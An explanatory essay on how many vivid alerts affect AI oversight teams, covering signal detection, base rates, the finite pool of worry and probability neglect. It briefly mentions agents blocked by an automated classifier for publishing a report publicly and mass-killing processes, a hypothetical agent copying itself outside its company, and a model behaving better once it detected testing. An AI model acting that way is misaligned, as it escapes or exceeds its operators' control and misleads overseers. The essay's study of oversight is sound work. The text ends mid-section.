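# How many vivid risks at once affect the judgment of AI safety oversight teams

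## What do AI oversight teams decide, and what counts as poor judgment?

AI oversight means watching what artificial intelligence systems do and stepping in when they may cause harm. In much of this work, an automated monitor checks the activity of AI systems and their users and raises an alert when something may be dangerous. The people on an oversight team review these alerts and decide whether to stop, escalate or allow what the systems do. They receive many alerts at once. Most are false or minor, but a few describe something frightening, such as a planned shooting or an AI system that is slipping out of its operators' control.

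That mixture may harm judgment in two separate ways. Teams may give too much weight to vivid dangers, which are easy to picture and stir strong feeling however likely they are. The number of alerts may also tire teams and make their judgment worse. How far either happens in AI oversight depends on what the teams decide and what counts as a poor decision.

An oversight team might be three people working an eight-hour shift at a company that runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own by running commands, opening files and sending messages. Some alerts concern an agent's actions, such as trying to post a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Some concern users, such as somebody who has spent the evening describing gun violence to a chatbot. Others come from tests, such as one in which a new model behaved better once it had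 detected that it was being tested. The team starts with triage, choosing which alerts to examine first, which later and which not at all. For each alert it examines, it can allow the activity, investigate it, stop it, or escalate, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists the failed upload among three real actions that an automated check blocked inside the company. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The second alert looks much more like a disaster, but the upload would probably have been harder to undo, because a published report stays public while a training job can usually restart from a saved copy.

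### Who does the overseeing

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They separate real-time oversight, in which people halt or override single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many outputs and have the system redesigned or retrained. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties, though real jobs fit these layers only roughly.

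A developer who approves an agent's commands works in real time. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts the developer for approval before acting. By Anthropic's account, this means dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. On August 14, 2026, the company began starting new sessions on several of its plans in a mode where an automated classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the developer goes back to approving actions. Developers using this mode therefore make fewer decisions, and those decisions are probably more unusual. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

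A laboratory's incident responders work closest to the systemic layer. They read the logs behind an alert, work out whether odd behaviour happened once or is a recurring pattern in the model, and ask for changes to the system. Gaube and colleagues point out that warning signs may drift over time or appear only in aggregate, so responders cannot find some of their evidence in any single session.

Other oversight staff review flagged users. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described one case to a Canadian minister. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers judged whether it broke the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral. Months later its owner became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting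 Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it.

The EU's AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act will also require organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

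None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Most systems in use by then will be subject to the duty only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer approving commands on an ordinary software project will usually not be subject to it.

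Article 14 names one psychological hazard, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. The article sets no limit on how many alerts one person may face and no rule for which to open first.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A reviewer can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm about something harmless. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and how readily they call a case dangerous. Everyday talk about "good judgment" doesn't distinguish the two.

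Suppose every case leaves the reviewer with some impression of danger, which we can write as a score. Dangerous cases score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's ability is the distance between the groups. The threshold is the score at which the reviewer reacts. In the usual textbook version, where both groups follow bell curves of equal width, ability is

*d′ = z(share of dangers caught) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)*,

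where *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the mean. A lower threshold catches more dangers and raises more false alarms. Only greater ability reduces both kinds of error together.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows why the distinction between threshold and ability matters. The monitor caught the account and people looked at it, so detection did not fail. The reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company required before calling the police. O'Leary wrote that by February 2026 OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and would now refer the same account. This change lowered the threshold. The company had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases, which may have raised ability. The published figures cannot separate the two effects, because more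 referrals could result from better judgment or only from a greater readiness to refer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also notes that the company gave no baseline for that number.

The hardest part of the job comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Suppose a company's agents and users produce 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 9 dangerous sessions and about 200 harmless ones. The team therefore receives about 209 alerts, and the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real dangers, is 4.3%.

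This is a good monitor by most standards. Its alerts are mostly false because it flags 2% of harmless sessions, which outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more dangerous sessions. The table shows this tradeoff using the bell-curve model above, with the monitor's ability held fixed and ten minutes allowed to review each alert.

| Monitor's threshold | Dangers caught, of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
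|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags 0.2% of harmless sessions) | 6.8 | 20 | 25% | 4.5 hours |
| As in the example (flags 2%) | 9 | 200 | 4.3% | 35 hours |
| Lenient (catches 99% of dangers) | 9.9 | 1,563 | 0.6% | 262 hours |

The three people on the imagined shift have 24 hours between them, enough to review 144 alerts. With the monitor at its middle setting, they leave about 65 alerts unopened. If they choose which alerts to open at random, they will miss about 3 of the 9 real dangers. At the strict setting, they can easily review every alert in the day, but the monitor lets more than 3 dangerous sessions through without an alert.

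Low base rates also make some popular measures of judgment nearly useless. Somebody who dismissed all 209 alerts unread would be right about 96% of the time. Similarly, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. That may well be right, and there is better evidence for it in the fact that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which shows they can push back when they engage. This evidence is still weak, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

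### Harm averted per minute

If accuracy will not do as a yardstick, something else has to. For Gaube and colleagues, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. A team with 209 alerts and time for 144 also has to count its minutes, so the natural standard is the expected harm that each minute of review averts:

*value per minute = (p × L × r) / t*

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that loss that a review would prevent, and *t* is the length of the review in minutes.

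Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes and two alerts, each of which would take ten minutes to resolve fully. The frightening alert is that an agent may be copying itself to computers outside the company. The probability is 0.001 and the loss would be 1,000, in whatever unit the team uses, so the expected loss is 1. The dull alert is that a wrong setting may be exposing customer records. The probability is 0.1 and the loss would be 50, so the expected loss is 5. Review therefore averts 0.1 units of expected loss per minute for the frightening alert and 0.5 for the dull one. Choosing the frightening alert averts 4 fewer units of expected loss than choosing the dull one.

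This is misallocated concern, which means giving attention to one risk when the same attention to another would have prevented more expected harm. It happens only when attention is scarce. If the reviewer had twenty minutes, both alerts would get resolved, and the order would matter only if one of them could not wait.

A frightening alert can still deserve to go first. The one in the example would if its probability were above 1 in 200, if the loss were above 5,000, or if a check took less than two minutes. The standard is hard to apply during a shift, because hardly anyone can tell a 1-in-1,000 alert from a 1-in-200 alert by looking at it, and there are no past cases to count for a kind of disaster that has never happened. People who would give a catastrophe more weight than its size alone implies can raise *L*, provided they apply the same scale to every alert. The standard is therefore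 better at defining mistakes than at helping people avoid them, but it is still much better than counting correct answers for comparing ways of working over thousands of alerts.

The standard for poor judgment also applies to the decision, not its outcome. A team that opened the dull alert first and then suffered the 1,000-unit loss would have judged well but been unlucky. Similarly, the shooting in Tumbler Ridge does not by itself prove that OpenAI's reviewers judged badly in June 2025. Settling that would require knowing how many accounts that looked similar at the time were not followed by violence, and how much a police referral would have harmed those users.

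### Four failures that look alike

"Poor judgment" can mean at least four things in this work, and the same two alerts help to separate them.

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for two alerts, one dull and one about an agent copying itself. The reviewer may pay too little attention overall, spending half a minute on each alert and approving both. Alert fatigue, in which people respond less after seeing many alerts, would look like this, and the reviewer would miss more problems in dull and frightening alerts alike. A reviewer who focuses on the wrong risk works as hard as ever but spends all ten minutes on the self-copying agent, and so misses fewer problems in frightening alerts and more in dull ones. More effort would not fix this, but reviewing alerts in a better order might.

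Overreaction is an error in how people respond to a risk after they have looked at it. Suppose the team shuts down every agent in the company, causing a loss of 20 units, to remove an expected loss of 1. The team may have looked at the right risk, but its response was out of proportion. Probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is, could cause this error. It could equally lead a reviewer to open the wrong alert.

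A team can also take the right first step and then stop too soon. It finds and fixes the faulty setting, then closes the case without checking whether an outsider has already copied the records or whether the same mistake exists in three other places.

The four failures overlap in practice. A company-wide shutdown takes up hours that other alerts needed, so overreacting to one risk can leave too little attention for the rest. An investigator can't identify the failure from a count of misses alone, because thin attention, misplaced attention and an early stop all leave real dangers unresolved. To tell them apart, the investigator has to know which alerts people opened, how long they spent on each and what they did next. Many vivid risks at once could plausibly produce any of the four, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

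## Does worry about one risk use up worry about another?

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a frightening alert and none on a dull one may have run out of time. Another possible explanation is what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the idea that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. If this is right, frightening alerts would do harm even on a quiet shift, because they would make every other danger feel smaller.

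A related idea, the finite pool of attention, is that more attention to one threat leaves less for others, even if worry stays the same. Tests of the two ideas have had very different results.

### From spacing out bad news to a budget of worry

The Association for Psychological Science credits the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the term in 1991. They asked people whether they would rather have two emotional events, such as two losses, close together or further apart, and people generally preferred to spread them out. Linville and Fischer proposed that coping draws on a limited emotional resource that recovers with time. Their finding is about when people prefer to get bad news, and it doesn't show that someone who becomes more worried about one risk becomes less worried about another.

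In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, asked why the public felt so little alarm about global warming and whether campaigners should make it more vivid. She warned that doing so might lower concern about other risks, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry".

The main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers, who worked through the same planting decisions twice. Each time they rated, from 0 to 10, their worry about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. The second time, they first received a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. In each round, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about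 climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. Weber describes no comparison group that repeated the exercise without the forecast, so political worry might have faded only because farmers were answering the same question again. The correlations compare different farmers, and a farmer whose crops depend heavily on rain has good reason to worry more about weather than about taxes. Weber also doesn't report whether worry about costs and prices fell, as one would expect if all four worries drew on one pool.

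Weber never gave the pool a size, and how strict the prediction is depends on that. In the strictest version, a person's worries add up to a constant:

*W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ = C*

If a person's total worry is fixed at *C*, then when worry about one threat rises by two points, combined worry about the others must fall by two points. In a looser version, *C* is only a ceiling, and a rise in one worry lowers the others only when the person is close to it. The looser version is much harder to refute, because people whose worries all rise together may just not have reached the ceiling yet. Both versions predict that worry about a threat can fall when worry about another rises, even if the first threat is as dangerous as before and people have learned nothing new about it.

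A fall of this kind could still have another cause. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* points out that people under acute pressure may deliberately give a chronic risk lower priority. They could do this without having used up their capacity for worry. The main rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts the opposite, that worry about one threat raises worry about others.

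### What happened to climate worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 was close to an ideal test because it gave almost everybody a large new worry within weeks and did very little to make climate change less dangerous.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth question asked how serious it was for "you and your family", and the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (0.09 standard deviations). Belief that climate change was real and caused by humans rose slightly, if anything. After three months of lockdown, 55% of the sample still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19. The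 two were almost level as threats to the UK.

Over roughly the same period, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. People were tweeting about climate less relative to nearly everything else, and the added tweets about covid could explain only a little of the drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, and adding that many to an otherwise unchanged conversation would have lowered the climate share to about 0.143%.

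The UK survey has two weaknesses. It measured beliefs about seriousness more than felt worry, and Evensen and colleagues call for measures that capture emotion better. The fourteen months between survey rounds included school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. However, people who had heard of such events did not change their view of climate change's severity any differently from people who had not.

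Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, asked about worry directly in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), which opens by acknowledging that there was no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis. They followed six cities in the United States, Italy and China. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, reports about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, collected between December 2019 and August 2020.

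As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. When COVID-19 cases went up, worry about both tended to go up too, and people who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about climate change. These findings are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the hypothesis. The two worries may be linked partly because people see the pandemic and climate change as similar, but Sisco and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the link.

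Their results are correlations. If lockdown made people more anxious about everything, that could hide slight competition between worries. So the pandemic evidence is strong against a fixed total of worry, but weaker against a mild tendency for one worry to displace another. Even attention did not behave like a simple fixed sum. On Twitter and in the news, attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was causing the economic trouble. A new threat seems to take attention mainly from unrelated threats and can bring attention to related ones.

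### Why tweets are a poor measure of worry

Other researchers studied the same pandemic and concluded that people do have a finite pool of worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, list Smirnov and Hsieh's Twitter study among the work supporting this idea. As COVID-19 cases rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and the tweets they did post expressed less fear. Smirnov and Hsieh took both changes as signs that people had less worry left for climate change.

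The fall in the number of tweets is better evidence about attention than about worry. Tweeting takes time, so someone who spends the evening posting about hospitals has less time to post about glaciers, but may be just as worried about them as before.

The drop in fear can happen without a change in worry, although it looks more like one. Suppose people post 100 climate tweets a day, 60 of them fearful and 40 dry comments on energy policy. If the fearful posters switch half of their tweets to the pandemic and the policy commentators carry on as usual, 70 climate tweets remain, 30 of them fearful. The fearful share drops from 60% to 43%, but nobody has become less afraid of climate change. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask the same people over time how worried they are, which is roughly what the surveys did.

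Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, make the opposite complaint about surveys, that people may report high concern because it is socially approved, while doing little about it. They measured behaviour instead, using all the links Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. The median daily share of links mentioning climate change or global warming fell from 0.25% to 0.05% in late March 2020. The absolute number also fell, so dilution by links on other subjects doesn't explain this drop either.

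The complaint somewhat weakens the evidence from any single survey. It matters less for a comparison over time, because people presumably felt pressure to sound concerned about climate change in 2019 too. The two kinds of evidence are also easy to reconcile. People kept believing that climate change was serious, and largely kept worrying about it, but they read and talked about it less.

### Newer tests, and the one nobody has run

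Błaszczyk and Dyczek tested the hypothesis on people living through a war. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 2,014 adults in Ukraine and asked how far the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about climate-related weather in the next three years. Just over half answered 10. Of these, 56% were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or lower. Adjusted for age, sex and region, their odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times those of the least affected group (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 3.08). People who answered 6 to 9 did not differ clearly from the least affected.

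This is the reverse of what a fixed budget of worry would predict, but a survey taken once cannot show that the war caused the extra worry. People who choose the highest rating on one scale may also choose the highest on the next. Błaszczyk and Dyczek add that respondents may not have separated climate change from the environmental damage of the war.

The earlier studies they review had mixed results. Studies from the 2008 recession found some decline in climate concern, and a study of Norwegians during the pandemic found a small one. Concern rose in several other European countries. In an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policies, but a German experiment by Rinscheid and Koos found that war did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action. Support for a policy differs from worry, though, since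 someone who wants the next billion euros to go to defence may be just as worried about the climate as before.

The most useful experiment for an oversight team would randomly assign people to see one, three or ten threats, including one that everyone sees, and measure how much they worry about that shared threat and how long they spend on it. None of these studies did that. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* comes closest in one respect, because it models five kinds of worry together in 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. But it uses the same five throughout, so it cannot show how a longer list would affect worry.

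### Do stories about AI catastrophe crowd out its present harms?

The same argument comes up in the debate about AI. Critics often object that focusing on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first (3,000 people) and third (4,800) took place in the United States, and the second included 1,500 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom.

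Most participants read five headlines with short summaries. Depending on their group, all five were about existential risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how people who read the existential-risk stories differed from the control group. An adjusted *p* below about 0.05 means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, even allowing for how many outcomes Hoes and Gilardi tested.

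| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
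| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The stories made existential harm seem more plausible, and six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though most of those increases are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh estimate, for perceived impact in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points. This is the only result here that supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement. Based on the unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment is unlikely.

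However, the design made distraction hard to detect. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, and they never had to choose which problem to work on. Reading five headlines once is also mild exposure compared with months of frightening alerts.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. On that wider question, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that attention to AI's present harms has not decreased and has sometimes grown alongside talk of existential risk. This is a fair reply to the claim that one debate has silenced the other. It is less reassuring where budgets are fixed, because public interest in AI as a whole was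 growing fast, and both topics could gain at the expense of something else. An oversight team with three people on shift has no extra attention to give when a second problem arrives.

### What carries over to a reviewer with a queue

The length of the shift limits a reviewer's attention, with hardly any need for a psychological explanation. The imagined three-person team had time for 144 of its 209 alerts. If one frightening alert takes up four hours of somebody's time, the team can open only 121. If the alerts are chosen at random, the expected number of real dangers left unopened rises from about 2.8 to about 3.8. This increase is the same however the team feels about the rest of the queue. These figures hold only if every review is equally good, but people have a limited review capacity and may also get worse over a long session.

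The evidence gives little reason to expect that a team worried that an agent might be copying itself would also come to care less about exposed customer records, as it would if people had a fixed amount of worry. An alarming incident is at least as likely to make reviewers more worried about everything for a while, which would lower their threshold for stopping or escalating activity of every kind. This is an extrapolation from surveys of the public and would be worth testing on people who do the job.

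If attention is limited but worry isn't, a team can stay worried about a risk it has stopped examining. A manager who asks whether everyone still takes data leaks seriously may get an honest yes from people who haven't opened a data-leak alert in two weeks. Logs of which kinds of alert people opened, and when, are a much better source on which risks the team is still examining.

The manager also can't count on worry to bring attention back. During the pandemic, concern about climate change held up for months while Americans shared far fewer articles about it. Sharing recovered briefly in autumn 2020, which Spisak and colleagues attribute to record wildfires, heat and drought. An oversight team that returned to a neglected type of alert only after a serious incident would be too late to prevent it.

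Professional reviewers may be either less or more prone than the public in these surveys to let one danger displace another. Members of the public choose what to read about, while a queue can show a reviewer a dull alert they would never have chosen. Training, written criteria and colleagues may also keep a reviewer's judgment of one danger from drifting when another appears. But a survey respondent can call ten threats serious in a minute, whereas a reviewer has to leave some alerts unopened. The public studies also track attention over weeks and months, while a reviewer may switch between alerts every few minutes. These studies are therefore decent evidence that worry and attention can change independently, but poor evidence about how much attention a particular frightening alert will take from the next one in the queue.

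## Do vivid dangers make people ignore probability?

A reviewer who spends four hours on a frightening alert may think the danger is likely, or may have pictured the disaster and barely considered its probability. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) gave the second reaction that name and argued that it is strongest when a danger stirs intense feeling.

Sunstein says that large differences in probability can still change what people do, but when feelings are strong, the effect is far smaller than standard theory predicts. He also expects people to neglect probability less when they can see what they lose by it. He cites a study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. An oversight team rarely sees this loss, because the alert it passes over to open another one stays unopened.

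A vivid image can also make a danger seem more likely than it is, which is a different mistake from ignoring probability. One reviewer might think an alert has a 20% chance of being a real danger, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, because a similar incident was in the news. Another might accept the 1-in-1,000 figure but act as if it were 20%. Telling both reviewers the true probability would help only the first. Sunstein admits that in practice it is often hard to tell which mistake someone is making.

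### Small probabilities are hard to judge anyway

People have trouble with small probabilities even when they are calm. Sunstein describes a study in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked people what they would pay to insure against various risks. The average offer was about the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It also hardly changed between risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000.

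Each person in that study saw only one risk, and 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million both look small on their own. Most educated people can tell which is worse when they see the two together, but they still struggle to judge how much worse. In one survey that Sunstein cites, over 40% of people offered the same amount for safety despite a large difference in risk. In another, people offered only 20% more to remove a risk of 12 in 100,000 than to remove one of 4 in 100,000, when theory would predict three times as much.

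Showing alerts together probably helps reviewers see which danger is more likely, but that is enough to decide which alert to open first only if the possible losses are similar. If one danger could cause ten times the loss of another, reviewers also need to know whether it is less than a tenth as likely.

People also round small probabilities down to zero. In insurance experiments, many people paid little or nothing for coverage when the probability of a loss was below some threshold, and far more than the expected loss when it was above. Ignoring a small probability is often sensible for one person facing one risk. Sunstein points out that it is a poor policy for a regulator, since a risk of 1 in 500,000 faced by 200 million people means 400 expected victims. An oversight team is in a similar position. If it dismisses 10,000 alerts that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real, it will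 dismiss about ten real dangers.

Evidence for Sunstein's claim therefore has to show that strong feeling makes people even less sensitive to probability than they already are.

### The kiss and the shock

The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some people imagined an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, while others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. All of them stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median offer to avoid the penalty was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at 99%. For the shock, it was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

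If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7, or 70 times as much. To avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, they offered about $1, only five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

In another experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When they imagined getting their choice for certain, 35% took the kiss. When they imagined only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Standard theory rules out such a switch, because lowering both chances from 100% to 1% shrinks both options by the same factor:

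*0.01 × u(kiss) > 0.01 × u($50) only if u(kiss) > u($50)*

Here *u* is how much the person values each prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people give a 1% chance more weight when the prize stirs emotion. But the whole result was that 14 of 20 people chose the kiss in one group and 7 of 20 did in the other.

The kiss finding did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) retested 28 published findings with 125 samples of people from 36 countries and territories. Of the 7,218 people given the kiss choice, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when the chance of getting it was 1%. This is a small effect in the opposite direction from the original (*d* = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03, compared with *d* = 0.74 in the original). About half of the 28 findings did replicate, so the project was able to detect effects.

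The replication tested only the kiss result, not the shock result. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page, part of an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 work. The kiss result now deserves very little weight. The shock result is more relevant to oversight because it is about dread, but it remains largely untested in its original form, and the kiss result's failure to replicate is a reason to trust it less.

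In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had 37 participants lie in a brain scanner and choose between risks of real shocks, such as a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a milder one. They then estimated how far each person's choices distorted the stated probabilities, on a scale where 1 means no distortion and lower numbers mean more. The median was 0.685. Earlier studies of imaginary money losses had found 0.69 and 0.70, so the prospect of pain seems to have added no distortion.

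This is counter-evidence, but it doesn't cover the cases that matter most for oversight. The lowest probability tested was one in six. Participants had also sat through 120 trials in which they might get a shock before they made their choices, so they may not have dreaded it much by then. The comparison with money also relies on different participants in other experiments. *Money does not stink* made the comparison directly, matching unpleasant smells to the amount each person would pay to avoid them. With real smells and real losses, people were less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with money.

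### Choosing between side effects

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of choices between imaginary medicines. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause these side effects. They also chose between pairs of money lotteries, in which each side effect was replaced by a loss of the amount the student had named for it.

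A student might be willing to pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. If drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever and drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, the expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the student should choose drug B. The student should make the same choice if the side effects are replaced with losses of 20 and 25 francs, because the probabilities and amounts are the same.

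Students chose the option with the higher expected value 61.0% of the time when the outcomes were money and 49.4% of the time when they were side effects. On average, a student's choices in the money and side-effect versions of the same problem differed 46% of the time.

Pachur and colleagues compared these choices with a simple rule called minimax. A person using it picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad and ignores probability. In the example, this person takes drug A, because fever is less bad than insomnia, and would still take it if the chance of fever were 90%. Minimax best described 45% of students when they chose between drugs, but only 5% when they chose between lotteries.

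A third experiment measured how often 96 students looked at probabilities and outcomes, which they had to click on boxes on a screen to see. In problems about money, they looked at outcomes 5.6 times per problem and at probabilities 5.5 times. In problems about side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and at probabilities 4.0 times.

Students looked at everything less when choosing between drugs, including probabilities, but the share of looks that went to probabilities fell only from 50% to 47%. That drop is small compared with the claim that 76% of students in this experiment chose between drugs by a rule that ignores probability. They may have seen the probabilities and then given them little weight.

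The 49.4% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Pachur and colleagues built the problems so that the drug with the worse side effect usually had the better expected value. Someone using minimax would therefore usually choose the drug with the worse expected value. In an ordinary set of choices, the gap would probably be smaller. The side effects and sums of money were also imperfectly matched. Students said that memory loss would upset them more than losing the sum they had offered to avoid it (9.5 against 7.5 on a ten-point scale). If they had put too low a price on memory loss, avoiding it was more reasonable than it looks. However, Pachur and colleagues got much the same results when they used the students' ratings of upset instead of the prices.

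### Ignoring probability or distorting it

A person can respond weakly to probability without ignoring it. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people make risky choices, allows for this by turning each stated probability *p* into a decision weight:

*w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)*

A lower *γ* makes the person less sensitive to differences in probability, and a higher *δ* makes every bad outcome weigh more. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tested this account against minimax in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*. They gave 82 students 44 problems of each kind, including some with very small or very large probabilities.

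For money, the average *γ* was 0.49 and the average *δ* was 1.72. For side effects shown without prices, the averages were 0.34 and 5.58. The weights below are calculated from these averages.

| Stated probability | Weight for a money loss | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 54% |
| 10% | 37% | 73% |
| 50% | 63% | 85% |

On these figures, raising the chance of a side effect from 1% to 50% increases its weight in the decision by only a little over half.

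It is less clear which account is right for side effects. Prospect theory best described 95% of students when they chose between money losses. When they chose between side effects without prices, minimax best described 31% and prospect theory 29%, while neither described the other 40% better than random choice. The comparison also penalised prospect theory for its flexibility, because it has four adjustable numbers and minimax has one. Some people seem to ignore probability when an outcome upsets them, but there is no good evidence that most do.

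Suter and colleagues tested whether students used probabilities less for side effects only because a side effect such as insomnia has no number to multiply by its probability. They showed half of the students each side effect with its price beside it, which barely changed their choices. Putting a loss figure next to a frightening alert might therefore help less than one would hope, although these prices were the students' own and not an outside estimate.

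*The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* (Suter, Pachur and colleagues, 2015) found the same weaker response to probability in 23 people undergoing brain scans. These studies share a method and several researchers, so their results are not fully independent.

### What vivid wording adds

An oversight team can change how an alert describes a danger, but not the danger itself. The side-effect studies compared different outcomes, insomnia and losing 25 francs, so they provide little evidence about the effect of wording. A better test would be to describe the same danger plainly to some people and vividly to others.

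Sunstein tested this by asking 83 law students in Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a repeat of the experiment at Harvard. The table gives the average offers.

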